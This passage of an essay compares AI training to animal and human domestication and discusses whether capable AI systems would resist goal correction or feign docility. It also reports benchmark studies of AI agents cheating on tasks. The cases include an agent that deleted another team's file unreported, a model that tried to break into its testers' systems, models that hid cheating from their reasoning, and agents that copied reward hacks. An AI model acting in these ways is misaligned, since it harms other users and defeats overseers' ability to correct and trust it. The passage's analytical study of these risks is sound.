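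Planners also have their own reasons to accept some kinds of correction. A pianist who wants to play well is glad when a teacher corrects her fingering, because this helps her reach her goal. But few parents would take a pill that made them stop loving their children, even if they knew they would be happier afterward. The human willingness to learn is therefore only weak evidence that a planner would let people change its goals. Tallinn suggested that planners also have a reason to follow rules, since people who do so are easier to predict and therefore to trust. This reason lasts only while a planner needs other people's trust.

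Some researchers think humans became docile through *self-domestication*. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham argues that ancestral groups executed their most violent bullies, and that over many generations this made people calmer. He points to similarities between humans and domestic animals, such as shorter faces. Much of the support for this comparison comes from an experiment that Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. He bred farm foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations some wagged their tails at people. Some also had floppy ears or patches of white fur.

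Kathryn Lord and colleagues criticized this evidence in 2020. They pointed out that the foxes came from Canadian fur-farm stock that people had bred for decades, and that some of the supposedly new traits already existed in that stock. They also found little evidence that domestic animals in general share one set of these traits. Belyaev's foxes did become tamer, but human faces may have become shorter for other reasons, such as softer food.

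If Wrangham is right, though, the history of human docility is not entirely comforting, because selection against troublemakers weakened an inherited drive toward hot-tempered aggression without removing the ability to plan against other people. He argues that humans have much less hot-tempered aggression than chimpanzees do but are very capable of planned violence, including the executions that he thinks tamed them.

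### Dogs and their breeders

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares think selective breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection in the wild. One argued in 2026 that developers, like dog breeders, choose both the situations a learner faces and the behaviour they favour. Dogs have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Most of the breeds that do were bred to be aggressive.

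The same critic expects gradient descent to work even better than breeding, partly because it doesn't depend on useful mutations arising. A language model can also represent ideas like human welfare, which no dog's genome could encode. But the critic accepts that a model can understand what people want without acting on it, and that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with owners they liked better.

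The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will subject AIs to natural selection and so favour selfish ones that seek power. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that selection in the wild favours selfishness because animals that protect themselves tend to leave more offspring. Domestication can reverse this, as when a breeder doesn't breed from a dog that bites. Similarly, people decide which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by outcompeting its rivals in the wild. Competition between companies needn't favour dangerous products, since flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs which copied themselves without human supervision could become very dangerous.

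Boudry and Friederich also stress that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. An army could select AIs for killing, just as people have bred dogs for fighting. Breeders who didn't understand genes sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, and developers likewise don't fully understand the networks they train. The paper gives good reason to doubt that AIs will acquire selfish drives as animals did. But it sets aside the argument that self-preservation and resources are useful for almost any goal, so it doesn't address resistance that comes from planning.

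This omission matters most when Boudry and Friederich discuss deception. An AI that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. They reply that the AI would already need to be selfish to do this, so deception can't explain how it became selfish. This answers Hendrycks's argument. But an unselfish AI that cared only about proving theorems would have the same reason to pretend if it expected its developers to remove that goal.

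Dogs are a poor test of this possibility because they plan so little. Josep Call and colleagues reported in 2003 that dogs took more forbidden food when the person who had forbidden it turned away or closed her eyes. Dogs can exploit a moment's inattention, but no dog can work out that breeders reject aggressive animals and then hide its own aggression until it has had puppies. Dogs therefore show that selection can produce friendliness, but not that friendliness would last in an animal able to plan against its breeder. Humans are more informative, since they can plan and have lived under social rules for a very long time. They obey most of those rules, but some also plan ways to evade them, such as digging escape tunnels.

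### Cheating by current models

Tests of current AI systems can show whether more capable ones behave worse. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

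The test has 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, and Faisal puts its true rate between 1.2 and 7.8 percent. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

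GPT-6.2 Astra was not among the models that cheated most, as it should have been if greater ability always made models cheat more. The older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, more often than Opus 5.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between capability and cheating in its tests of hacking skills either. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that the way developers train a model strongly affects how often it cheats. This supports the breeding comparison, because it suggests that developers can make models more capable without making them cheat more.

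A low rate of cheating doesn't show that a model has no goals. A model that finishes difficult tasks honestly still "wants" to finish them in Soares's sense. Its training may have given it an aversion to cheating, or taught it which kinds of cheating people notice. The score can't distinguish these possibilities any better than a parent can by watching a child. A high rate doesn't prove that a model has strong goals either, since the agent that deleted the file may have been careless. Cheating on a task is also different from resisting shutdown or retraining.

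One incident at AISI came closer to what Soares described, because a model treated its testers' systems as an obstacle. AISI had accidentally given the model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI doesn't infer from such cases that a model intends to deceive anyone. It also found that models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning and, when asked afterward, called it wrong less than half the time.

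A model's behaviour can also depend heavily on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents that used six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate get away with it. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with no examples to copy, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't seen one. An agent's score when tested alone is therefore not a reliable measure of a fixed goal.

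These agents readily adopted what others did, so they were docile in something like Simon's sense. But that didn't make them easy to correct, since most of them copied a cheat even when a label marked it as rejected.
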